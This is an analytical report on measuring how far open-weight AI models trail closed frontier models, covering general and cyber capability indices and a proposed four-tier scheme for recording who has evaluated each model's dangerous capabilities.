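In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap varied a lot over that period. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

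Epoch repeated the exercise for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed leader had not been significantly better. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. These results do not establish that open models had fallen further behind, because the two studies cover periods of very different length and calculate the average differently, and four months is well within the first study's interval.

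Both studies use a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. In the October study, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126, because the difference was not statistically significant. In the May study, an open model qualified if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the bootstrap samples. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

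The stricter figure agrees better with the 8-point gap in scores. According to Epoch AI's trend, the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. A tracker that compares scores without allowing for noise should expect the best open models to be about six months behind.

In Epoch's data from September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scores 157.3. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 133 days earlier, and the leading closed model was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. But the lag is always smallest on the day a strong open model comes out, and it grows until the next one does. The same caution applies to the 93-day lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, which also comes from a different index.

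*How far behind are open models?*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, uses individual benchmarks instead of an index. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and records when the first closed model and the first open model reached them. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. The method is easy to follow and needs no statistical model. However, it leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached yet. Those lags are still growing, so excluding them makes the average too short, especially for recent months. The method also assumes that testers have run all the major models on every benchmark, which according to the study is not usually true.

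Even a correctly measured lag may not reflect practical usefulness. When R1 came out, it was only three points behind o1, the best closed model. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. The paper considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 the first wave of open models that can do many of the coding tasks for which companies pay Anthropic.

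### What distorts a lag

Contamination makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. A model is contaminated if its training data contained test questions or their answers, so a high score partly reflects memory. Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests without seeing the questions. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and suggests that open-weight developers may optimise harder for public tests. At 14 points a year, inflating an open model's score by three points would shorten its apparent lag by about two and a half months.

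A commenter on the LessWrong study gave a possible example. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but slightly better on Epoch's general index, with 148.2 to Grok 4's 146.9. One reversal doesn't prove contamination, since the two models may have different strengths. But if an open model regularly scores worse against its peers on private tests, its tracker entry should mention it.

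Unreleased closed models can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public results. If a company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, an open model that matches it in September is three months behind the release but six months behind the finished model. A tracker can't reliably correct for this, but it can define the frontier as the best publicly available model, which outsiders can check, and say that the true gap may be larger.

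Hosting, by contrast, can make a model score below its real ability. Testers often can't run a very large open-weight model themselves, so they pay a company to host it, and that company may use a compressed copy or the wrong settings. Epoch's data include runs of Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and of GLM-4.7 hosted by Together, alongside other runs of the same models. For each benchmark, Epoch keeps a model's highest score across hosts and settings. This suits a safety tracker because a capable attacker would also look for the best configuration. It helps less if testers have used only one host, and it slightly favours models with many runs, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

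Missing scores can also exaggerate the lag. In October 2025, Epoch said its estimate of the current lag was probably too large because it had too few results for new open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Nobody has measured all these effects together, so subtracting a standard correction from every score would create false precision. For today's leading models, which testers cover well, the known reasons for understating the lag probably matter more than those for overstating it. A tracker should therefore treat a published lag as closer to a minimum and avoid a cut-off that depends on differences of a month or two.

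### Four kinds of cut-off

The simplest cut-off on the index is a fixed score, with every model at 150 or above counted as frontier-capable. This rule is easy to apply and never drops a model because a competitor improved. It also suits the idea that a certain level of ability is dangerous regardless of what other models can do. But the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so within two years a fixed score would admit models far behind the leaders. Epoch has also said that it may revisit the two models that define the scale, and if it replaces them, a score of 150 would no longer represent the same level of ability.

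A tracker can instead admit models within a certain number of points of the leader. This rule follows the frontier automatically, but a single exceptional release can remove every open model from the register in a day. The rule also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals.

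A cut-off set in months admits a model if it is at least as good as the best model of, say, a year ago. The tracker needs only release dates and the order of the scores, so the result would stay the same if Epoch stretched or compressed the scale without changing the order. A weakness of this rule, which Brundage and colleagues conceded, is that its strictness depends on the speed of progress.

Finally, a tracker can take the top ten or twenty models. This keeps the list at a predictable length, which helps a small team plan its work. But a model's rank depends on how many versions each company releases. In the September data, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro came eighteenth with a score of 155.2. Of the seventeen models above it, thirteen came from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the ranking included only each company's best model, DeepSeek would have come seventh.

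This example of how much the choice of cut-off matters assumes a leading score of 167 in mid-September 2026, close to Epoch's trend for that date. GPT-5 led with 150 a year before that date, and GPT-5.4 Pro led with 158.6 six months before it. The other scores come from the September data.

| Rule | Score needed | Model at 155 | Kimi K3 at 157.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 150 | 150 | Passes | Passes |
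| At most 8 points below the leader | 159 | Fails | Fails |
| At most 6 months behind | 158.6 | Fails | Fails |
| At most 12 months behind | 150 | Passes | Passes |
| Top ten | 157.3 | Fails | Passes, in tenth place |

The model at 155 is 12 points below the leader, so it fails the 8-point rule. It passes the 12-month rule because it is 5 points above the best model available a year earlier. Both rules sound like reasonable definitions of "near the frontier", but they give different results here because the leader gained 17 points in the year and the stricter rule allows a gap of only 8.

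The 8-point rule would have emptied the register when the new leader appeared, because Kimi K3, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the September data, would have failed it. Two weeks earlier, when Claude Fable 5 led at 162.5, the rule required only 154.5 and Kimi K3 passed. The average gap between the best open model and the closed leader was 8 points in early 2026, so a cut-off at that distance puts even the best open model at risk of failing. A six-month rule has the same defect.

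For a tracker of open-weight models, twelve months is the better choice. It leaves room for the usual lag of four to six months and for a fair amount of error in measuring it. Brundage and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum also use twelve months, so the results are easier to compare with existing definitions. The main drawback is that more models qualify, and someone has to look for their evaluations. That extra work seems acceptable when the alternative is to leave out the most capable weights that anyone can download. Under this rule, a model is frontier-capable on a given date if its score at least equals that of the best model publicly available twelve months earlier, with both scores from the same edition of the index.

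A tracker with a different purpose could reasonably use a different cut-off. For example, one that advises on emergency responses to new releases might include only models within six months of the frontier, even though its list would sometimes be empty. Whatever the cut-off, the tracker's maintainers should set it before looking at which models pass, so that they can't adjust it to include a notorious model or leave out an inconvenient one.

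### Scores close to the cut-off

Under the 8-point rule, the cut-off on 1 September was 154.5. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro passes with a score of 155.2 (interval 153.5 to 157.2), while the 31 July version of the smaller V4 Flash fails with 154.4 (interval 152.2 to 156.1). The cut-off separates these two models even though their scores are too close, given the intervals, to show a clear difference in capability.

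The leader's score is also uncertain. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, and if the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 9 points. That range includes 8, so even Kimi K3's status would be in some doubt. The proper calculation compares the two models within each bootstrap sample, as Epoch does in its lag study, because some errors affect both. The 12-month rule happened to avoid this problem in September 2026 because the leader a year earlier was GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition. In most months the older leader's score is uncertain too.

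A tracker could admit every model whose interval reaches the cut-off. This would reduce the risk of leaving out a dangerous model, which for a safety register is a worse mistake than searching for evidence on a harmless one. But it would also admit some models mainly because nobody had tested them enough. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 143.8 in September, but its interval reached 157.8, higher than Kimi K3's score. An open model with an interval that wide would qualify. Requiring the whole interval to be above the cut-off would exclude new models because they, too, had not been tested enough.

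The better solution is to assign each model's status by its published score and to mark the model as borderline if its interval includes the cut-off. The tracker then searches for evaluations of borderline models on both sides of the cut-off. Readers who prefer a stricter or looser list can make their own from the scores and intervals.

### Models without a score

Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and known errors in the tests. New models often take a while to meet this condition. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, but it had no score in Epoch's data at the end of May. By September it had a score of 149.2. OpenAI's o3, which led the index a year before V4 Pro's release, had 147.1, so V4 Pro had been frontier-capable under the 12-month rule since its release. A tracker that treated a missing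 score as a failure would have left V4 Pro out for at least its first month, when interest in its risks was probably greatest.

Epoch AI may take longer to test smaller models. In the discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member explained that Epoch prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

The formula can turn a single result into a provisional score, but only a rough one. A new model could easily score 59% on WeirdML, which converts to about 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which converts to about 140. Expert guesses can also be wrong. In October 2025, Epoch thought it likely that gpt-oss-120b would improve on DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1. Once Epoch had enough data, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower, at 140.7 to R1's 142.0, though their intervals overlap.

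The 12-month rule is easier to apply because the tracker only needs to know whether the new model is at least as good as last year's leader, not its exact score. The tracker can compare the two on every benchmark both have taken, preferring tests run by outsiders and tests with private questions. If the new model wins most of these comparisons, the tracker lists it provisionally and starts looking for evaluations. If there are too few results to compare, the tracker should mark the model "not yet scored" and set a date to check again. It must keep this status, which is about ability, separate from "unreviewed", which is about the search for evaluations.

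### Revised scores

Epoch recalculates all its scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if its weights don't. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 study and 140.6 in May 2026. The increase of nearly six points equals about five months of progress at the frontier.

Revisions can also change whether a model qualifies. In the May data, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4, so an 8-point rule required 151.4, and Kimi K2.6 just passed with 151.6. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro had risen to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 had fallen to 151.0, so against the same leader it failed by 2.7 points. Kimi K2.6 would have passed the 12-month rule comfortably in both datasets, because the leader of May 2025 scored about 147 in each.

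A tracker should therefore download the whole index on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, and take all scores for a given decision from one download. Each entry needs the score, its interval and the date of the download. Mixing scores from different editions can create or hide a difference of several points. Mixing scores from different sources is worse. Anthropic, for example, has a version of the ECI that uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the institute, cautions that scores from this version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

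### Whether the status expires

When Llama 3.1-405B was released in July 2024, it scored 129.0 and the best closed model scored 130, so it was frontier-capable by almost any definition. By September 2026, it was more than 33 points behind the leader and about 21 behind the best model of a year earlier. Whether it belongs in the register depends on what the reader wants to find out.

The tracker should record, in separate columns, whether each model was frontier-capable at release and whether it still is. The status at release should not expire, because it is needed to assess how well developers test their strongest open models before release. If old models dropped out, the record of how Meta or DeepSeek behaved in 2024 would be lost. The current status should expire when a model falls behind, so that readers can see which downloadable models are near the frontier today.

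A practical advantage of the 12-month rule for current status is that the expiry date is known in advance. A model at 155.2 would lose its status on 5 February 2027, one year after GPT-5.3 Codex raised the frontier to 156.2. A model at 155.0 would lose it eight weeks sooner, because GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1 in December 2025. The closed frontier rises in steps, so a tiny difference in score can change the expiry date considerably. New data may move either date.

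The status at release should change only if the tracker gets new information about the past, not because a new closed model takes the lead. When a model gets its first score months after release, the tracker compares it with the score of the best model available twelve months before the release date. If a later download reverses the result, the tracker corrects the entry and keeps the old value in a log.

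A model's frontier-capable status expires only because newer models have moved ahead. That doesn't make the model safe, so the tracker should keep its entry and everything it has recorded about the model's dangerous capabilities.

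## Frontier status in a single risk domain

Two models with nearly the same general score can differ greatly in one dangerous skill. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Claude Mythos Preview 158.3, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview built a complete working exploit (an attack that uses a software flaw) for 70.8% of the Firefox targets in one test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A tracker that looked only at the index would treat the two models as nearly equal. Both are closed, but open-weight models could differ in the same way.

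A general index favours mathematics and reasoning, so a large improvement in hacking barely raises a model's score. Developers can make such an improvement without training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes every gain to later training. Z.ai advertised "emergent cyber capabilities" in its announcement.

General scores can also make a model look stronger in a domain than it is. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, and the model with the highest overall score, GPT-6.2 Astra, did badly in software engineering. A developer might deliberately weaken a model in biology by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated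 tasks. A filtered model could therefore score at the frontier on a general index while knowing little about dangerous biology.

### The UK institute's study of cyber capabilities

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of the gap in a single domain. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. For each, AISI looked for closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

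One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI chose these from its set of 96 so that it could compare the results with its older ones. It grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in security, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

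GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each model's closest closed matches were the same.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

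AISI concluded from these results that recent open models trail the closed frontier in cyber by 4 to 7 months. Its earlier tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. The narrowing is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because those earlier evaluations were internal. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it was released, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be longer than seven months.

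AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, partly because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell, when a model stalls, whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities outside cybersecurity.

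These lags can be converted into differences in the length of tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the closed leaders can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as open-weight models that lag by *L* months, which is 1.8 times as long for a four-month lag and 2.8 times for a seven-month lag.

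These factors may be too low for the period since April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above the trend. In May, before GLM-5.2 was released, Help Net Security reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. AISI says its study can't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Three months later, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) based its estimate on Epoch's Cyber ECI, which applies the method of Epoch's general index to cybersecurity tests alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the main scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. GLM-5.3's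 lead dates from October, and Chinese developers have released new models since.

GLM-5.3's lag is at the upper end of AISI's range even though it is a stronger model than GLM-5.2, probably largely because AISI and Epoch count differently. AISI counts from one release to another, while Epoch appears to count back from October, when it published the result. The first closed models to score above 160 came out in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By AISI's method, the lag is about four months, or somewhat longer if measured to the release of the weights.

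| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Its release |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | Its release |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Its release |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months | Its release |
| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

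The tests also differ in which cyber skills they measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the index as of June, when it combined about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test how well a model can build exploits, and only one focuses explicitly on defence. The best models had already nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch found for discovering flaws in source code. Open models may be closer to the frontier in discovery than in exploitation. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Because a cyber score averages different skills, a tracker should note which skill it mostly reflects.

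Coverage is another weakness. Some benchmarks in the June version were OpenAI's internal tests, with results taken from the company's own documents, so GLM-5.3 probably has no score on them. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests. When Epoch converts scores into time, the uncertainty can be large. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

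The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. All three estimates fall between four and seven months, but they are not independent, because Epoch's index includes AISI's narrow tasks and "The Last Ones", along with two tests that Lyptus ran. Lyptus also found that results depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. When the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from two million to ten million tokens, the tasks it could handle grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. A lag measured with a low token limit may therefore not hold for an attacker who uses a higher one.

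Open models' apparent extra lag in cyber, compared with their general lag, may come partly from the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which measures general capability, while AISI's cyber estimates for the same model were 4 and 7 months. However, *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applies here, a general lag of 3.4 months on public tests could be nearer six or seven months on private ones, and most of the difference between the cyber and general lags would disappear.

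### Biology

Nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for biology, although the data to estimate one exist. SecureBio, an organisation that builds biosecurity tests for AI, has a public dashboard of its results, covering models from nine companies, more than a dozen measures and over three years of data. One measure, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well models troubleshoot difficult laboratory protocols. It is among the biology tests that developers use most often, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities.

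A tracker could estimate a lag from such a test, but the lag would apply only to that test, not to biology as a whole. Many of the virology questions include images, so a model that reads only text could look further behind in biological knowledge than it is.

Closeness to the frontier is also less informative in biology. SecureBio reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines, and a model that trails them by a year may have done so too. A tracker should therefore record both a model's lag and whether it beats the expert baseline. If no usable result exists, the tracker should enter "not measured". Using the model's cyber lag instead would be a guess, and it could be far off if the model's training data was filtered.

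### The argument for a lower threshold

Whether a model is dangerous is a separate question from how close it is to the best models. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than closed ones. They consider together where a model runs, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A closed model's developer keeps some control over where it runs and who might misuse it, whereas open weights reach everyone from casual users to well-funded teams at once. Because of this greater exposure, a less capable model can cause more harm than society can absorb.

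The argument rests on two reasons that a tracker should keep separate. The first is that testing the released version gives only a lower bound on what further training could bring out. The second is that more people can use the model without oversight, however accurate the test score is.

Suppose regulators worry about closed models that score 60% on some test, and further training would raise a particular open model from 50% to 60%. If testers examined only the released version, the threshold for concern should be 50%. If they trained the model further and then measured 60%, the score already accounts for modification. Any reduction of the threshold below 60% would then have to be based on exposure alone, because lowering it for modification would count modification twice.

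The GLM models offer some evidence for the first reason. If Z.ai's account is right, two months after GLM-5.2 the company had built a model on the same base that was much more capable at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another team with enough skill, data and computing power could in principle have attempted something similar, though few teams have Z.ai's resources.

Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a formula. They also allow that the acceptable level of capability could rise over time, because outside researchers can find problems in open models that a closed developer would miss, and defenders can use the weights themselves. This makes the threshold hard to use in a register, because the same weights could be above it in some years but not others, or dangerous for one country but tolerable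 for a better-prepared one.

### The marginal-risk argument

Many releases look less worrying when judged by marginal risk. If an open model only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools, publishing it adds little danger, even if its abilities look alarming on their own. Tse and colleagues also accept this reasoning and recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models. They note that most current evaluations don't do this systematically.

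For assessing misuse, it is fairer to compare GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, the best model that was already downloadable, than with GPT-5.5, because an attacker who uses GPT-5.5 has to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 in cyber, so it adds nothing new to the abilities that already exist, but the increase over GLM-5.2 looks substantial. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while also helping defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

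The comparison also changes the case for restricting closed models. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open models had made the dispute about access to Mythos irrelevant. That was probably premature, since in October the best open model still scored five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. Once an open model matches it, restricting Mythos Preview will protect much less.

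Price also matters, because a cheaper model with no new abilities can still let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, which allows more than forty times as many attempts with V4 Pro.

Marginal risk is a good basis for deciding how much care a release needs, but not for leaving a model off a register, because nobody can know how much risk a model adds until someone has evaluated it. A tracker can instead use marginal risk to set priorities, searching first for evidence on models that appear to lead other open-weight models in a risk domain.

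### Recording general and domain status separately

Each model should have a general status and a separate status for every risk domain, with the measure and date next to each. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already separates its findings this way, as in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which reported cyber capabilities apart from mathematics, software engineering and science.

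The twelve-month cut-off works for domains too, as long as both models' results come from the same domain test or index. A six-month limit would have excluded nearly every open model that AISI tested in 2025. When measures give different results, the tracker should use the one on which the model does best, because a capable attacker would use the model for what it does well. By this rule, V4 Pro qualifies in cyber on AISI's narrow tasks, and its entry should mention its weaker result on "The Last Ones".

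A result in a single domain should be able to add a model to the register but never remove one. A model that passes the general cut-off stays on the register even if its biology status is "no" or "not measured", and the tracker still searches for its evaluations in every domain. A model that nobody has tested in biology can't pass a biology cut-off, and this rule solves most of that problem. It would still miss a specialist model with a modest general score and no domain tests.

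Every entry should also state whether the model qualified on general ability, cyber, biology, or some combination. GLM-5.2 would be labeled "general and cyber", while a model trained mainly for hacking might be labeled "cyber only". Counting these groups together can inflate the share of models that have been evaluated. Suppose 20 models qualify on general ability and outsiders have tested six of them (30%) for dangerous capabilities. If five more models then qualify only because of strong results on an outside laboratory's cyber test, the share rises to 11 of 25 (44%), although nobody has tested any more of the original 20. A tracker should calculate the share from the models that qualified on general ability and list the domain-only entries separately.

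## The four evidence tiers and the rules for assigning them

Once a model is on the register, the tracker records what anyone has published about its dangerous capabilities. It sorts this evidence into four tiers: none found (0), model card only (1), developer evaluation (2) and independent evaluation (3). Borderline cases are common. A developer may say in a model card that it tested for biological risks without giving a result, or may sum up an outsider's findings in one sentence. Unless the rules settle such cases in advance, two people can read the same documents and assign different tiers.

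No public tracker seems to use exactly this scale, although a few searches of the web and research preprints could easily have missed a small or new one. The nearest is Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform, which covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control for models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. However, it tracks how risky the models are rather than who has tested them.

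*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published scale, which scores reporting on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Each report gets a 0 for no evaluation, a 1 for a vague mention, a 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, or a 3 for a full account. A separate column records whether the developer or a third party did the work. The tracker's tiers instead depend largely on the source of the evidence. The rules below are therefore proposals, which borrow from existing schemes where possible.

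### What each tier requires

**Tier 0** means that a documented search found neither a model card nor a test result. The search log should list the sites, search terms, languages and date. At a minimum, the search should cover the developer's website, the page that hosts the weights, any technical report, and the publications of the main outside testers. Without a log, readers can't distinguish a thorough search from a quick look. (A model for which nobody has searched is "unreviewed", not Tier 0.)

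**Tier 1** means that the developer has published a model card but no usable dangerous-capability result. The card must include some information about how the developer made the model or what it is for, so a page of download instructions doesn't count. A long document can still lack a result. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded a 22-page technical report with no content on safety evaluations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a long safety card but makes quantitative evidence optional, so a developer could leave that part blank, describe how the model responds to harmful requests, and still be at Tier 1.

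**Tier 2** means the developer reports a dangerous-capability result and names or describes the test. A result is a specific finding that could have come out differently, such as a score, a number of tasks solved or a comparison with human experts. If the test is public, its name is enough, because readers can look it up. For an internal test, the developer has to say what the model was asked to do.

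A developer's statement that "we found no significant risk" therefore does not count as a result. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to those for a similarly capable model a few weeks earlier. The companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to take their word for it.

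A stricter rule could also require the number of test questions, the date, and whether a person or another AI model graded the answers. The safety-card template has fields for all of these. They are worth recording, but requiring them would push many genuine evaluations down to Tier 1, the same tier as companies that published no results.

**Tier 3** means that a named body outside the developer ran the tests and published the results in its own words. The last condition matters because developers choose what to quote. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract or don't name them. If nothing exists except the developer's summary, the model gets Tier 2 when that summary includes a result and a test, and Tier 1 when it doesn't. This rule will sometimes undervalue a serious outside test, but the developer can solve the problem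 by letting the tester publish. (Whether a paid contractor or a competitor counts as an outside body depends on separate conditions for independence.)

A study's tier depends on who ran the tests, not who designed them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI evaluated its open-weight model gpt-oss with four biology evaluations from SecureBio. Because OpenAI ran them itself, the study belongs in Tier 2. A third-party review of a developer's work doesn't count as outside testing either, because it adds no test results. Brundage and colleagues mention that third parties reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss. The entry should mention such a review, which can make the developer's results more credible.

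### Assigning a tier

After completing the search, a coder answers these questions for one version of a model in one risk domain, and stops at the first yes:

1. Did a named outside body run a dangerous-capability evaluation and publish its own results? If yes, Tier 3.
2. Did the developer publish a dangerous-capability result and name or describe the test? If yes, Tier 2.
3. Did the developer publish a model card? If yes, Tier 1.
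4. If every answer is no, Tier 0.

The questions start with the highest tier because a model can reach a high tier without passing through the lower ones. Three invented releases show how this works.

In Heron's model card, the company says that the model "underwent rigorous testing for biological and cyber risks" and that it found nothing of concern. The card also lists twenty benchmark scores in mathematics and programming. The company names no test for biological or cyber risks and gives no results, and the benchmarks measure only general capabilities, so Heron is at Tier 1 in both the biological and cyber domains.

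Marlin's developer reports that the model scored 31% on a named virology test. It also describes 40 hacking tasks, of which the model solved 12, and adds that "an external partner confirmed our findings". Nobody outside the company can identify the partner or read its results, so Marlin is at Tier 2 in both domains.

Osprey's developer uploaded the weights with only download instructions. Four months later, a university laboratory published the results of its own cyber tests on the model.

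| Release | Domain | Outside results? | Developer result and test? | Model card? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Biology | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Heron | Cyber | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Marlin | Biology | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Marlin | Cyber | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Osprey | Biology | No | No | No | 0 |
| Osprey | Cyber | Yes | No | No | 3 |

Osprey gets the highest tier in the table although its developer published the least. The tracker should therefore answer all three questions, even after answering yes to one, and publish the answers next to the tier. Readers who care about developers' conduct can then look at the middle columns.

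Coders should work from original documents, not news coverage. For example, before assigning a tier based on The Next Web's article about GLM-5.2, a coder would have to read the underlying evaluation to see who ran it and whether it tested dangerous capabilities or only refusals.

Even clear rules leave some disagreement. Reuel and colleagues had two people independently score 390 items using a written guide. The scores matched exactly in 333 cases (85.4%) and differed by more than one point in 15. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 for reports published at release and 0.83 for later ones. The tracker's coders need less judgement about detail, so they might agree more often, but nobody has tested this.

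Coders can also disagree because they have found different documents. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade how well developers had engineered 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 grades stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. If this carries over to human coders, a second person who only rereads the first person's documents will miss the larger source of error. A frontier tracker has few enough entries that two people can search separately for each one, assign tiers, and then compare their results.

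### What a tier measures

A tier shows who produced the best-sourced evidence about a model, not whether the model is safe. AISI's cyber study puts GLM-5.2 at Tier 3 for cyber, but its finding that the model was only months behind closed models is a reason for more concern. A weak, untested model may be harmless and still be at Tier 0.

Computer security has long treated these two things separately. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a product's assurance level reflects how rigorously evaluators checked it, regardless of which security functions it claims to have. A simple product can therefore have a high assurance level.

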